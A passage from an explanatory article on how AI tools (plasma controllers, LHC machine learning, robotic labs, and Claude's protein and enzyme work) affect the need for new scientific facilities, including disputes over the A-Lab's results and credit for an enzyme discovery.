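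The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, a twentieth of what a full set of masks for an advanced chip can take. At a few cents an hour, that would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the layouts would not need new kilometre-long vacuum tubes, and one would use two 36 W lasers instead of Voyager's single 152 W laser. But someone still has to build a prototype to find out whether real mirrors behave as well as simulated ones. HALHF's designers face the same problem, on a larger scale, with the plasma collider their optimiser helped plan.

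### Controlling plasma

Fusion researchers have used AI in much the same way as the LIGO team. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in simulation and then used it to run the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. It held the plasma in several shapes and once kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at the same time. Engineers normally design a set of controllers for each new shape, so a trained controller could let them try more shapes on the same machine.

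*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more dangerous problem, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. This tearing instability can lead to a disruption. At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the team's AI estimated the risk of a tear and adjusted the plasma's heating and shape to keep that risk low.

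If controllers like this work on larger machines, operators could run closer to the limits and get more fusion power from the same magnets. Researchers would still need SPARC or ITER to study a plasma that mostly heats itself.

### More from the same collisions

At the LHC, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and computers have to discard nearly all of the data immediately. For well over a decade, physicists have used machine learning to search the rest for rare events, so its benefits are unusually well measured.

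Physicists express the strength of a signal in standard deviations, or sigma. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the amount of data, so:

extra data needed = (sensitivity with machine learning ÷ sensitivity without it)² − 1

*Machine learning at the energy and intensity frontiers of particle physics* (Radovic, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods for several studies of the Higgs boson. ATLAS and CMS are the LHC's two largest detectors.

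| Study of the Higgs boson's decays | Without machine learning | With machine learning | Extra data needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, two photons | 2.2 sigma | 2.7 sigma | 51% |
| ATLAS, two tau particles | 2.5 sigma | 3.4 sigma | 85% |
| ATLAS, bottom quarks (2011–12) | 1.9 sigma | 2.5 sigma | 73% |
| CMS, bottom quarks | 1.4 sigma | 2.1 sigma | 125% |
| ATLAS, bottom quarks (2015–16) | 2.8 sigma | 3.0 sigma | 15% |

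In the best case, software improved the result as much as running the collider for more than twice as long would have. This saves time on an expensive instrument, but better analysis can't find particles that are too heavy for the LHC to produce.

### Robotic laboratories

Robots can run small experiments around the clock. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) sent a robot round an ordinary laboratory in Liverpool to look for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, using each set of results to choose the next mixtures. The best mixture was six times as active as those the robot started with.

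The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is a more disputed case. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced the target.

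*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. About two-thirds of the reported successes, the paper argued, were probably known materials in which the atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The automated X-ray analysis had not been good enough to tell the difference. The A-Lab's leaders replied that their main aim was to show that a laboratory could make materials by itself. The robots did run the experiments, but the number of experiments doesn't show how many discoveries were made if the laboratory can't reliably identify its products.

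AI has done better at designing proteins. Finding a small protein that binds to a chosen target has historically taken months of computation and screening, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. In August 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reported that Anthropic's Claude models had succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested designs and says its robots work many times faster and more cheaply than people pipetting by hand. Any medicine made from one of these proteins would still have to go through clinical trials, as other AI-designed drugs do.

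In another test, Claude wrote a chemical analysis in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report came four days after the first measurement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that a chemist needs 30 to 60 minutes per sample for this work. Most of the four days was therefore probably waiting time, which a laboratory might also reduce by reorganising its work.

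### The search for new enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

A search for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA found more than 200,000 of them and picked out 3,500 candidate systems, 20 of which were written up in reports, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). In one family, the gene for the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the gene-editing system. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, write that Claude recognised the pattern by reading the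 DNA directly. Standard software searches only for features people have specified in advance.

Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that when one of the viruses infects a bacterium, the repeats are copied into separate short pieces of RNA. This suggests the repeats do something, but by mid-October nobody knew what, or had shown that the system could edit genes.

There is also a dispute about who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research had already described "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations there, and that he decided to stop using Claude.

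Anthropic denies this. It said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberate copying and says he can't prove that it used his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic understates how much people guided the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Outsiders can't determine who made the discovery first until they can compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's.

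Other biologists disagree about how much the finding matters. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing". According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The search was quick because other laboratories had already sequenced the DNA. Working out what the enzyme does will take more experiments.

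### Has AI made any new facility unnecessary?

No government or company appears to have dropped a planned frontier machine because AI made it unnecessary. CERN still wants the Future Circular Collider, and gravitational-wave astronomers are planning detectors with much longer arms than LIGO's. Chipmakers use AI to calculate masks, but they are building more fabs than before, largely to supply AI companies.

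AlphaFold has come closest to replacing expensive instruments, because many biologists can now use its predictions where they once needed time on a synchrotron or an electron microscope. It replaced individual measurements, though, and biologists still use the machines for proteins it predicts badly.

Better software can also make new hardware more worthwhile. Buchli and colleagues point out that as long as control noise limits LIGO, reducing other kinds of noise brings little benefit. If AI removes the control noise, improved mirrors and lasers become a better investment. Machine learning at the LHC may have a similar effect, since it would also extract more from the collisions of a larger machine.

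It is too early to judge what the newest AI can do. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and CERN does not expect a decision on its next collider until around 2028. Physicists were already using machine learning on LHC data in 2011, and AlphaFold succeeded in 2020, but neither of these older methods has reduced the demand for new machines.

An early sign of change would be a funding agency approving a smaller or cheaper machine because an AI-designed version could do the same job. Physicists could test some of Krenn and colleagues' layouts fairly quickly on a small prototype before committing to change LIGO itself.
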